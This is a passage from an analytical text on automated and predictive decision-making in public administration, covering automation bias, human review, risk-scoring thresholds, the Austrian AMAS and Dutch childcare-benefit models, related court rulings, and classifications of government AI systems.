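Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but they did not seem better at accepting correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

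*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the training include cases the organisers know to be wrong. This seems more useful than a general warning about automation bias, because officials can practise finding errors. The exercises should also contain correct drafts that look odd, or officials may learn to reject anything unusual.

#### An independent first judgment

The official can also decide before seeing the software's answer, which has better experimental support. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which deciding first reduced overreliance on AI. The participants preferred and trusted designs that didn't require this, so officials may look for ways around it.

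The program would also save Irena almost no time if she calculated all 200 benefits before opening the drafts. She could instead answer only the questions that require judgment, such as whether two tenants live as a couple, before seeing the program's answers, and leave the arithmetic to the program. The study of Dutch police suggests that a wrong first judgment could still make her reject a correct answer, so a colleague might need to look at cases where she and the program disagree.

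#### Random audits with planted errors

An authority can measure how well its officials catch errors by giving them some drafts that it knows to be wrong. Suppose the town puts 50 such drafts among Irena's cases and makes sure that any she confirms are withdrawn before letters go out. If she returns 35, she has caught 70 per cent. With so few drafts, her true rate could easily be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties.

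The town must also check a random sample of the genuine drafts she returned to find out how many were correct. Otherwise, an official who returned every draft would get a perfect score. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since an income of zero is much easier to notice than an outdated income.

There is little direct evidence that such audits improve officials' work. Research on accountability suggests that they could, provided officials don't see them as a trap. The audits are more clearly useful for measurement, because a record of Irena's clicks is ambiguous on its own. The town would have to repeat them, since behaviour changes. In Kentucky, for example, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned towards their old habits.

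#### Review of flagged cases only

An official has more time for each case if the program passes on only the doubtful ones. The child-protection trial offers some indirect support for this approach, since the benefits were greatest in complex cases, including those where workers expressed uncertainty. But the teams discussed every report, so the trial did not test a system that selects cases for review.

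The main danger is an error in a case that the program does not flag as doubtful, such as BOSCO's alleged refusal of eligible widows. People also tend to overlook problems when an automated system has raised no alert. An authority that reviews flagged cases should therefore also review a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### What a requirement of human intervention can achieve

A legal requirement for human review can ensure that someone has the power to act on information the program lacks. This helps when an applicant reports something unusual, such as Olga's care costs, provided the law allows the official to consider it. The requirement also gives people someone to talk to, which may justify it even if it never reduces errors.

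Requiring human review does not reliably make decisions more accurate or more equal. Review is most likely to produce good results when officials have their own information, enough time and a real chance to disagree, as the child-protection teams did. An official who approves 200 drafts a day has none of these, and disagreeing more often would not necessarily help her applicants. She would also struggle to notice a wrong rule that the program applies consistently.

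An authority that presents human review as a safeguard should know how many decisions are wrong before and after the review. If the review does not reduce that number, the authority should improve the program or the review. If the authority considers a program too unreliable to run alone, the fact that an official will see the results is not enough reason to use it.

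## Automation combined with prediction

Much of the research on human review concerns predictive software, such as software that estimates a child's risk of entering foster care. Corvalán's third level covers such software when it learns from past data. Unlike the other information in a file, a prediction is something nobody has established as true. An applicant's payslip shows what she earned, but a score of 0.71 reflects only how often similar cases had a particular outcome.

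### From past cases to an action

*El uso de sistemas predictivos automatizables en la actividad decisional* (Madrid Pérez, 2024) adopts a definition of a predictive model as a mathematical device for estimating unknown quantities from known ones. A town that wants to find incorrect benefit claims can fit such a model to the features of past claims that officials have checked. The model then gives each new claim a probability of being incorrect, such as 0.71. The town also sets a threshold for acting, such as 0.60, and chooses what to do with claims that score above it. It might ask for a payslip, stop the payment or refuse the claim.

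The software only finds the weights and calculates the probability. People choose the past cases, the features, the threshold and the action. The action matters most to the applicant, because the same score can lead to a letter or to a month without money.

Several authorities may also use the same prediction in turn. Madrid Pérez describes a prisoner in Catalonia whose three-day leave needed approval from a prison board and then a judge, before the case reached a provincial court in 2019. The authorities used a predictive system to support their decisions. If they all see the same score, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one wrong score could have influenced them all.

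### Facts, future events and the authority's own decisions

Authorities use models to predict three quite different things:

- **A fact about the person or the claim.** The Dutch tax administration estimated whether a claim for childcare benefit contained an error. The answer already exists, so an official can find it by checking documents.
- **A future event.** Austria's employment service estimated whether unemployed people would find work. Nobody can check this on the day of the decision, and the decision may itself change the outcome. Someone who gets a training course because of a low score may find a job thanks to the course.
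- **The decision that the authority or court would itself take.** Prometea proposes the solution from similar earlier cases. If the official then decides the same way, the prediction was right about the office's practice, but the practice may still be unlawful.

People can contest a prediction most easily when it concerns a fact that can already be checked. If the town suspects that an applicant earns more than she stated, it can check her payslip instead of relying on the score. Predictions about the future are harder to contest, because an unemployed person, for example, has no document to prove that he will find work by the summer.

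### The threshold in 10,000 claims

Suppose the town receives 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are wrong. Its model catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims and also flags 10 per cent of the correct ones. That sounds fairly accurate, but most of the people it flags did nothing wrong:

1. There are 200 wrong claims and 9,800 correct ones.
2. The model catches 80 per cent of the 200, which is 160.
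3. It flags 10 per cent of the 9,800, which is 980.
4. It therefore flags 1,140 claims, and 980 of them, or 86 per cent, are correct.

This is because correct claims are so much more common that even a small share of the 9,800 is a large number compared with 200. For at least half of the flagged claims to be wrong, the model could flag no more than 160 correct claims, or 1.6 per cent of them.

The town can raise the threshold to flag fewer people or lower it to catch more errors. The middle column shows the original threshold, and the other two show what a stricter and a looser one might do:

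| | Higher threshold | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 100 | 160 | 190 |
| Wrong claims missed | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct claims flagged | 196 | 980 | 2,940 |
| All claims flagged | 296 | 1,140 | 3,130 |
| Share of flagged claims that are correct | 66% | 86% | 94% |

The lower threshold catches 30 more wrong claims than the original but also flags 1,960 more correct ones, about 65 for each extra wrong claim caught. No calculation can show whether that is worth it. It depends on how much money a wrong claim costs and on what the town does to the people it flags.

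The model is still useful for choosing which claims to check. If officials checked 1,140 claims at random, they would find about 23 wrong ones instead of 160. But a flag is very weak grounds for a refusal, since the town would be wrong six times out of seven.

A Danish model called "Model Abroad" produced similar proportions. It looks for people who have moved abroad while still receiving benefits, and it uses their nationality. Fortune (2024), citing research by Amnesty International, reports that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of the model turned out not to involve fraud. This figure shows how many innocent people such a model can expose to an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prove that the model predicts badly, because random checks might have found even less fraud.

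### Austria's job-market model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system called AMAS in 2016 to estimate unemployed people's chances of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, who built the model, published a full example of its arithmetic in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018), including a formula for the chance that a newly unemployed person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months.

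The formula starts from a reference person. He is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, who works in services and lives in a region with a good labour market. He has no health impairment or care duties, has worked for most of the past four years and was never registered as unemployed in that time. He starts with a value of 0.10, and every difference from him adds or subtracts something. These are some of the weights:

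| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Female | −0.14 |
| Care duties | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Higher school-leaving certificate or degree | +0.01 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Little time in work over the past four years | −0.74 |
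| Registered as unemployed in one of those years | +0.65 |
| Registered as unemployed in three or four of those years | +1.98 |

A logistic function then turns the total, *x*, into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For the reference man, *x* is 0.10 and the probability is 52 per cent. With an apprenticeship, *x* would be 0.38 and the probability 59 per cent.

Suppose Lukas and Lena both resemble him, except that each has been unemployed once before, for a few weeks. Lukas's score is 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, which gives him a 68 per cent chance. Lena's score is 0.14 lower, which gives her a 65 per cent chance. If they have a child to look after, her chance falls to 61 per cent while his stays at 68, because the model counts care duties only for women.

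#### The three groups

The AMS sorted people into three groups. It put anyone with a chance above 66 per cent on the seven-month measure in the high group, anyone with less than a 25 per cent chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years in the low group, and everyone else in the middle group.

Lukas is therefore in the high group and Lena in the middle one. This could help her, because the AMS wanted to concentrate its most expensive support on the middle group. It expected people in the high group to find work largely on their own and planned cheaper counselling for the low group. A negative weight therefore hurts people mainly when it moves them from the middle group to the low one. The cut-off between those two groups uses a separate two-year formula, and Holl and colleagues do not give its weights. Among newly unemployed people with complete records, 5 per cent of women and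 3 per cent of men fell into the low group, while 21 per cent of women and 39 per cent of men fell into the high one.

In these records, the model was right about 85 per cent of the low group and 80 per cent of the high group. The low group made up 4 per cent of the 440,000 cases, so there were roughly 2,600 cases in which someone found enough work despite the low estimate. There were far more errors in the high group, where about 28,000 people did not find enough work within seven months, although the AMS would have expected them to need little help.

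#### Who benefits from support

The AMS planned to move expensive support away from people with poor chances because it thought the support did too little for them. But a prediction of who will find work does not measure how much the support helps. Suppose that in the middle group, 50 of 100 people find work without a course and 55 with one, while in the low group, 15 of 100 find work without it and 25 with it. The course helps twice as many people in the low group, even though more people in the middle group have jobs after it.

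Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested the plan on real data in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. They determined which group people unemployed from 2014 to 2017 would have been in, and compared those who received support with similar people who did not. Wage subsidies and jobs in non-profit projects helped the low group more than the middle one. For training courses, the gain in percentage points was larger in the middle group, but the relative gain was larger in the low group. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the planned shift would probably not have made the support more effective.

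A chamber of labour and the trade union federation, which represent workers, commissioned the study. Its method also can't rule out that participants were more motivated than the people they were compared with. But the AMS had not tested its assumption, and the study is the best available evidence on the point.

#### The court rulings

In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. The ban was due to take effect on 1 January 2021, the day advisers would have had to start using the system. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020 because the advisers kept the final say.

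The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed in its judgment of 21 December 2023, applying the SCHUFA ruling issued two weeks earlier (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It held that the score can itself be an automated decision if it largely determines a person's group, even when an adviser formally assigns the group. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely solely on the score, but the score could still have been decisive. The lower court had not established how much the score influenced the advisers' decisions, so the judges sent the case back.

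The judges also distinguished processing data from making automated decisions. Austrian law described the tasks of the AMS clearly enough for it to process people's data, including health data, to estimate their chances. But the judges saw nothing in the AMS's statute that would authorise an automated decision, so the AMS would need another legal basis if the score turned out to be decisive.

Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) analysed the case at this stage and saw significant risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure. On 1 September 2025, however, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that advisers always interviewed people first, could see an explanation of the score, and had to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. The system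 could not overwrite advisers' corrections, and managers monitored how often advisers made them.

The ruling is convincing about the system's rules but less convincing about how advisers would have behaved. The AMS had run only a voluntary pilot, and advisers may follow a score more readily once they have to use it every day. In training slides, the AMS (2020) called the score a "second opinion" and said that advisers decide, except in some cases, such as when a separate "perspective check" gave a different result from the adviser's.

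Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete the system and its data in autumn 2020, before it won the case, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, does not intend to revive the project.

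### The Dutch risk model for childcare benefit

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The benefits office of the tax administration used a "risk classification model" for this benefit and for housing benefit. The model scored the risk that a new application, or a change to an existing one, was inaccurate. The office used these scores to select claims for an official to examine.

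One of its features was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Another was how long the applicant had had a Dutch citizen service number. An adult with a new number has usually just arrived in the country, so this feature is less neutral than it looks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such a feature a proxy because it correlates with something else, in this case being foreign. The office stopped using the citizenship feature in 2018, but doing so does not remove the proxy.

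Officials had to review every claim the model selected, but nobody told them why its score was high. An official might look through a family's whole file without knowing whether the income, the childcare hours or the parents' nationality had raised the score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because the officials did not know either. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* adds that the parents had no right to an explanation of the algorithm's logic, because data protection law grants that right mainly for fully automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA judgment, they would have a better case for an explanation if the score had largely determined the outcome.

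Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) also criticises the model for learning from its own results without meaningful human oversight. In Amnesty's view, this created a discriminatory loop in which the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals.

The model was part of a larger scandal in which the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. Families fell into debt, and Amnesty describes mental illness, divorces and broken homes. The model did not cause all of this harm. It selected claims, but officials made the accusations, and under strict recovery rules a small mistake could cost a family the entire benefit. Some victims came under suspicion in other ways. A later official investigation left open whether people should receive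 compensation specifically for the use of the model.

The official findings on nationality are clearer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began its inquiry after a tip in April 2017 about the use of applicants' dual nationality. In its July 2020 report, it found that the office had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the risk model. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, accepted these conclusions. The office had stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with objections and complaints. It abandoned it permanently in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

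### Corvalán's condition for using prediction

Corvalán's condition of clear rules, consistent past decisions and fairly stable case law makes sense for predicting the authority's own decision, because past decisions are a good guide only if the authority would decide the same way again.

However, a rule-based system works best under the same conditions. In the child supplement example, the program compared Marko's income of 27,400 euros with a limit of 27,000. This is more reliable than looking at what happened to 500 similar families, and it gives Marko a reason for the decision.

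Prediction adds more when the rules are clear but the facts are scattered through long texts. A housing file may contain letters, medical certificates and earlier judgments. A trained model can suggest which of ten standard solutions fits the file in much less time than an official needs to read it. The official can then check whether the file meets the conditions for that solution. In such cases Corvalán's condition is sensible, and the model mainly helps the official find the right rule.

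The condition of stable case law has little bearing on predictions of facts or future events. For example, whether a parent has entered the wrong number of childcare hours does not depend on it. The Austrian model instead needed a stable labour market. In an example from Holl and colleagues, the model uses cases from 2016 and employment records from 2017 to estimate people's chances in 2018. With the same delay, people who lost their jobs in January 2021, during the pandemic, would have received estimates based on cases that began in 2019.

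### Why a correlation is not a legal reason

An authority that refuses a benefit has to name a legal condition that the applicant fails to meet, such as having an income below a set limit. A model instead relies on features that correlated with the result in past cases. Even if many people who moved as often as the applicant made incorrect claims, that is not a legal reason for refusal, because no law makes the benefit depend on how often someone moves.

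The Austrian weights reflect correlations, which can differ widely from causal effects. People who were unemployed in three or four of the past four years get 1.98 added to their total, which greatly improves their estimated chances. This is probably because seasonal workers lose their jobs every winter and get them back every spring. Having taken a training course through the AMS lowers the total by 0.21, even though Eppel and colleagues found that such courses help people find work. The weight is probably negative because advisers sent people with poorer prospects on these courses.

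The same applies to the weight of −0.14 for women. A defender of the model can argue that the weight reflects how employers behave, not a judgement about women. That may be right, and an adviser who knows that women face worse chances could offer them more help. But if the authority uses the estimate to give someone less help, it adds to the disadvantage employers created.

A prediction can therefore justify looking more closely at a case, but it cannot replace the facts that the law requires. This rules out refusing a claim because of a score. The objection is much weaker where the law requires a forecast, as when an adviser has to judge whether a course will help someone find work. Even then, the forecast has to estimate the effect of the course, whereas the Austrian model estimated people's chances of finding work.

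### Old errors and cases that need a new answer

A model can make an authority's old habit look like evidence. Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, each with 5,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are wrong. Officials distrust North, so they check 1,000 claims there and only 250 in South. They find 20 wrong claims in North and 5 in South.

If the developers label every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 0.4 per cent in North and 0.1 per cent in South. The model then rates North as four times as risky, so even more officials are sent there, and they find even more errors. If the developers use only the checked claims, the rate is 2 per cent in both districts. Developers can therefore partly avoid the problem if they know how officials chose which claims to check. It is harder to fix if officials picked individual files on a hunch and never recorded why.

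Models that predict the authority's own decisions can also learn to reproduce an unlawful practice accurately. Italy's education ministry passed over supply teachers like Carla for several years, until the highest civil court rejected its interpretation in June 2026. A model trained on the ministry's decisions from those years would have predicted that Carla would get nothing, and it would nearly always have been right about what the ministry did. Those decisions followed a clear trend, so they would have appeared to meet Corvalán's condition, even though lower courts disagreed about the rule.

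An official might also have followed the old practice, but a lawyer can persuade an official with a new argument. Such an argument won't change a model's prediction unless something like it affected earlier results. Developers can retrain the model after a court changes the law, but the old decisions will dominate the data until enough new ones exist. Until then, the authority would do better to stop using the model for the affected cases.

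### What explanation methods can add

Opacity was a serious problem in the Dutch system, but not every predictive model is opaque. Anyone can check Lena's 65 per cent with a calculator, for example. Galetta and Corvalán distinguish AI systems whose steps people can trace from those whose steps they cannot, such as artificial neural networks. An authority can often choose a traceable system, though it may be less accurate.

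When a model is too complex to follow, developers can estimate how much each feature contributed to a score with methods such as SHAP, one of the best known. Roughly, SHAP compares the model's results with and without a feature, in many combinations with the other features, and averages the differences. If the average score is 0.10 and an applicant has 0.71, SHAP divides the difference of 0.61 among the features. It might attribute 0.35 to her housing situation, 0.20 to a change in income and 0.06 to everything else.

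GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, shows SHAP values for a Danish model called "Really Single", which looks for people who claim benefits as single parents but may live with a partner. Housing features, including a score for "atypical" residents, strongly influenced its predictions. Knowing this, a critic can ask whether an unusual household is a fair reason for suspicion. With such values, the Dutch officials could have checked the relevant part of the file first.

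However, the method explains the applicant's score, not her situation. If she learns that her housing contributed 0.35, she still does not know which legal condition she allegedly broke. Explanation methods make a model easier to review, but they do not turn its output into legal reasons.

### Using prediction only to choose cases for checking

Many of the objections are weaker if the authority uses the score only to decide which claims to examine. An official then establishes the facts, and the reasons for the decision come from the law. In the example with 10,000 claims, the town would find seven times as many errors this way as it would through random checks with the same staff.

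But the Dutch model was also officially meant for selecting cases to check, and selection can itself do harm if the authority stops payments during the check, if officials treat a flag as a sign of guilt, or if the same groups have to prove their honesty repeatedly. Its effect depends on what happens to the 980 people whose claims were correct. The burden is small if each of them has to upload one payslip while payments continue, but if they wait three months for their money, the town does serious harm to 980 households to find 160 errors.

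Selection is much easier to defend if the town does three things:

- It keeps paying until an official has established an error.
- It tells the official which facts to check, but does not present the score as evidence.
- It also checks a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag.

The sample has to be fairly large. Only 40 of the 8,860 unflagged claims are wrong, so a check of 500 would find about two. Sampling is still worthwhile, because without it the town would learn only from the claims its model flags.

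### Coglianese's comparison with human officials

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, argues that critics should compare algorithms with real officials, not perfect ones. Officials get tired, have prejudices, treat similar cases differently and cannot always explain their judgments. If a model makes fewer mistakes than they do, refusing to use it also harms people.

This is a strong argument about choosing claims to check. If officials who follow their instincts find errors in 5 per cent of the claims they select, a model that finds errors in 14 per cent of its selections is better even for honest applicants, because fewer of them are checked for each error found. The town can measure both figures before it decides.

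The argument is weaker for final decisions. An official who refuses a claim must at least name a legal ground, which a court can examine, but a score provides no such ground. A model also applies its mistakes to everyone, as a program with a wrong rule does. Comparing models with officials also requires measurements of how well the officials do, which authorities rarely have. The AMS, for example, could have compared its model's estimates with estimates its advisers made before they saw the score.

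### The French limit on algorithms that revise their own rules

In a decision of 12 June 2018 on France's new data protection law, the Constitutional Council concluded that a learning algorithm that can revise its own rules cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision unless the authority controls and validates the changes. Its reason was that French law requires the authority to be able to explain in detail how an algorithm handled a person's case.

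The limit still applies, but it is not a complete ban on machine learning. If a French town retrains its model every January, compares the old and new versions on last year's claims and formally approves the new one, the ruling does not exclude the model, because it has not changed its rules without control. The ruling would exclude a model that adjusts its weights every night, because the version that decided a case may no longer exist by the time someone asks for an explanation.

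A model that stays the same can also fail the French test. If it is a large neural network, the town may know which version it used but still be unable to explain in detail why one family was refused. In practice, the duty to explain is the stricter requirement, and it favours fixed formulas and simple models like the Austrian one.

The ruling covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm, so it offers little protection against a model that selects people for an official to examine. The Dutch office could have argued that an official reviewed every flagged claim. Amnesty International (2026) cites France's own system for residence permit applications as an example in its assessment of risk profiling by governments. If officials make the final decisions there, applicants would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law instead.

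## How well the three levels sort real systems

Corvalán's scheme has one level for human intervention and another for prediction. A system can involve both, as when a model flags a residence permit application and an official then examines it, so it is unclear how much we can learn about such a system from the level it is assigned.

### One scale or two questions

The three levels sort systems by two different criteria, so they do not form a single ranking. Full automation and automation with human intervention differ in how much a person does, while automation combined with prediction differs from both in how the software arrives at its output. A predictive system can therefore involve more human work than one that only does simple calculations. For example, prosecutors read and amend Prometea's drafts, whereas nobody reads a fully automated German broadcasting fee notice before it goes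 out.

If the two questions are separated, there are four groups:

| | A person takes part | No person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the rules** | Polish job centres, where a program proposed a profile and a caseworker could change it | German broadcasting fee notices |
| **Software learned from data** | Prometea's predictions, which a prosecutor checks | Canada's visitor record tool, when it approves an applicant's eligibility |

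Corvalán separates full automation from automation with human intervention, but he puts all prediction in one level, whether or not a person is involved. His examples of prediction involve a person, which may be why he saw no need for a fourth level. Prediction without a person most needs its own name, because the result may be hard to explain and nobody sees it before it takes effect. France's Constitutional Council dealt with this combination in 2018.

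The Canadian example only partly fits its cell. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses the tool for visitor records, which let people extend their stay as visitors. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases. Officers developed some of its rules, and machine learning generated others from earlier files. An officer still does the security and criminal background checks and makes the final decision, so only the eligibility approval combines a learned model with no human involvement. A whole decision would fit the cell if, for example, a town automatically refused every benefit claim that its model scored above 0.60.

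The table is still crude. Its left column groups an official who copies the rent from a lease with one who decides the case, and its bottom row groups the short Austrian job-market formula with neural networks. Other classifications divide the columns or rows more finely.

### Røhl's six types

Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, sorts systems by how officials and software share the authority to decide. He distinguishes six types:

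- **A. Minimal automation:** the official does nearly everything, with little more than a word processor.
- **B. Acquisition and presentation of data:** the software also collects and displays information about the case.
- **C. Suggested procedural steps:** it also proposes what to do next, such as asking for a document.
- **D. Supported decisions:** it proposes one decision or a few possible ones.
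- **E. Automated decisions:** it decides alone, using fixed and explicit rules.
- **F. Autonomous decisions:** it decides alone, using relationships that it learned from data, that nobody has spelled out and that can change.

Automation with human intervention covers most of types B, C and D, which differ considerably in practice. Røhl describes a Danish child protection system that leads staff through the required steps but lets them choose the help a child gets, which makes it type C. An American system for disability benefits identifies "easy grants" and proposes that an official approve them, which makes it type D. A wrong step suggested by the Danish system may waste a week of an official's time, while an official can make a wrong grant proposed by the American system final with a single click. The boundary between C and D also matters legally, because duties such as giving reasons apply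 to the decision.

Røhl classifies systems by how people use them rather than by how their designers intended them to be used. Irena's program in the housing benefit office was designed as type D, but if she confirms all 200 drafts without checking them, it is type E. A heavier caseload can therefore change a system's type even if the software stays the same. Classifying systems by use is a strength, but an authority cannot be sure of a system's type until it has watched its staff at work.

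The six types share a weakness with Corvalán's three levels, because both mix two criteria. From A to E, the official does less and less, but E and F both exclude the official and differ only in how the software works. A neural network that its developers have stopped updating fits neither E nor F well, because it is fixed, like type E, but its rules are not explicit.

Types B to D in Røhl's classification can all include predictions, but the letter does not show whether a given system does. Røhl considers the classification unsuitable for research that focuses on predictive analytics. Corvalán's scheme is better in this respect, because a reader can see from the third level that a system uses a learned model.

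Røhl also leaves out systems that decide unless an official stops them in time, because he found no examples in administrative decisions. Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* uses a typology by Boos that includes them as "offloading". An authority that builds such a system should probably treat it as fully automated until it can show that officials intervene.

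### Human, automated and hybrid decisions

Ferrari Zumbini divides decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. She argues that the older division into bound and discretionary acts is no longer enough by itself to describe administrative practice. She still uses it alongside her own, so a decision of any of the three kinds can be either bound or discretionary.

Ferrari Zumbini's examples show why a classification must record both whether a person takes part in a decision and whether the authority has discretion. A speeding fine can be bound and automated, and a social benefit can be discretionary and hybrid if an official decides after seeing an AI-generated score. Some bound decisions remain entirely manual because an authority lacks the money or training to automate them, or because politicians chose not to. Corvalán's levels do not cover these manual decisions or record whether the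 law leaves a choice. A lawyer applying § 35a needs both pieces of information, which Ferrari Zumbini's combined scheme provides.

She also proposes different safeguards for each kind. If no person takes part, she wants strict testing before the system starts, regular reviews of its results and an easy way to challenge them. In a hybrid decision, an official who departs from a score should explain why, while one who agrees can simply cite the algorithm's criteria. This rule carries the same risk as the Polish requirement to justify only changed profiles.

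"Hybrid" is a very broad category. It covers both Irena's clicks and the American child protection teams that discussed every family, and it doesn't distinguish a calculator from a neural network. Corvalán's scheme at least separates those two kinds of software.

### Five classes of software

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, look only at the technology. They separate two kinds of system only if the difference affects what people can do, such as whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result. This leaves five classes:

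| Class | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People wrote the rules | TIERS, which checks eligibility for benefits in Texas |
| Glass-box | It learned its rules from data, and experts can inspect them | A formula that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| Black-box | Even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what it learned | A neural network that an authority trains on its own files |
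| General-purpose | A developer trained it for many tasks, and the authority adapts it | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | It pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings | The planned version of Bürokratt, Estonia's public-service assistant |

Automation combined with prediction covers at least the glass-box and black-box classes, but only a glass-box system would let someone like Lena recalculate her score. A general-purpose model adds another problem because an outside company usually controls its training, and the authority may not know what data the company used.

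The typology also matters for evidence, because findings about one class of system may not apply to another. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 frequently cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 55 per cent did not describe the system well enough to place it in a class. In 41 per cent of the papers, at least one conclusion went further than the system studied could support. Officials who follow a numerical risk score too readily may not do the same with a page of well-written text, and a label as broad as "prediction" makes it easy to overlook the difference between the two kinds of output.

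But the typology does not show who decides. If one town used a glass-box formula to refuse benefits automatically, and another used the same formula to choose which claims an official reads, both systems would be in the same class. Rystrøm and colleagues object to classifying systems by their role, because a system that "suggests" something may produce either a single score or several paragraphs. That is a good reason to record the technology as well, but not to drop the role.

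### Four hard cases

| Case | Corvalán's levels | Røhl's types | Ferrari Zumbini's kinds | Rystrøm and colleagues' classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves, officials handle the rest | Different levels for different applicants | E for some, B to D for others | Automated for some, human or hybrid for others | Usually one class for everyone |
| A score selects files for checking | Prediction | C | Hybrid, or arguably human | Glass-box or black-box |
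| Each step works differently | No single level | Several types | Hybrid | Possibly several classes |
| A language model drafts the decision and its reasons | Human intervention, prediction or both | D, if the official really reviews it | Hybrid | General-purpose |

#### Automated approvals

The same system can be fully automated for some applicants and not for others, as when a program grants benefits by itself but passes every other case to an official. Røhl cites Swedish figures on driving licence permits, where the system handled 54 per cent of cases alone, and staff handled 41 per cent with partial automation and 5 per cent manually. Calling that whole system "fully automated" would be wrong for 46 per cent of cases.

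The level therefore has to describe the route a case takes. Three of the four classifications can do this when applied to each route separately. The fourth, the technical typology, puts both routes in the same class because they use the same program, so it does not capture the feature that protects people from an automatic refusal.

#### A score that only selects files

*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, mentions systems that rate immigration applications as low, medium or high risk for fraud. The rating determines how closely people look at each application. Canada has a similar system for visitor visas. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), it sorts non-routine applications by complexity and sends them to officers.

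Røhl's type C best fits a system like the Dutch childcare benefit model, because the score affects the next step but doesn't directly affect the result. Corvalán's third level correctly includes it as a predictive system, but groups it with systems that propose a refusal.

Classifying the system as type C can still make it look more harmless than it is. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that officers who see a high-risk flag become more likely to look for reasons to refuse. This is a lawyer's assessment rather than a measurement of the flag's effect, but it fits the research on automation bias. If she is right, some of these cases are closer to type D, because the flag works as a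 proposal to refuse.

None of the four classifications covers what happens to people while they wait. A flag that leads to a request for one payslip gets the same label as one that stops a family's payments for three months.

#### A chain of different steps

In the Canadian visitor record procedure, the steps differ in both who acts and how:

1. The tool sorts the applications into routine and non-routine ones, using written and learned rules.
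2. It approves eligibility in the routine cases. An officer assesses eligibility in all the others.
3. An officer checks whether the person is admissible, for example by looking for a criminal record.
4. An officer grants or refuses the visitor record.

In a routine case, IRCC's tool may be the only one to have assessed eligibility, since the officer receives the file with that question already answered. IRCC stresses that officers always make the final decision and that the tool never refuses an application or recommends refusing one, but this describes only the last step. "Hybrid" is accurate for the whole procedure, but neither it nor "automation combined with prediction" shows that the tool may have assessed eligibility alone.

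The arrangement seems defensible, because a wrong finding by the tool at the second step favours the applicant, and an officer looks at every case before it is refused. IRCC now also includes the officer's notes with refusal letters, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). These notes can give the officer's reasoning, but they need not show how the tool sorted the file. One lawyer told New Canadian Media that applicants rarely learn this.

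Researchers who study what software can do also tend to work with units smaller than whole decisions. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) examined 201 British government services that involve a decision and described each one using a standard list of 193 tasks. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) proposes a system for school places that checks the conditions fixed by law, then presents the remaining legal options, with reasons, to the body that has the discretion. Assigning the whole procedure to one level would hide the division of work that makes it lawful.

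#### A language model that drafts the decision

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Suppose an official gives Marko's file to a language model and asks for a decision with reasons. Under Corvalán's scheme, this could be labelled automation combined with prediction or automation with human intervention. By prediction, he meant predicting the outcome of a case from similar past decisions, and the model predicts words but not necessarily that outcome. The process also resembles automation with human intervention, because the official completes or corrects a document. Neither label covers the main problem, which concerns the reasons.

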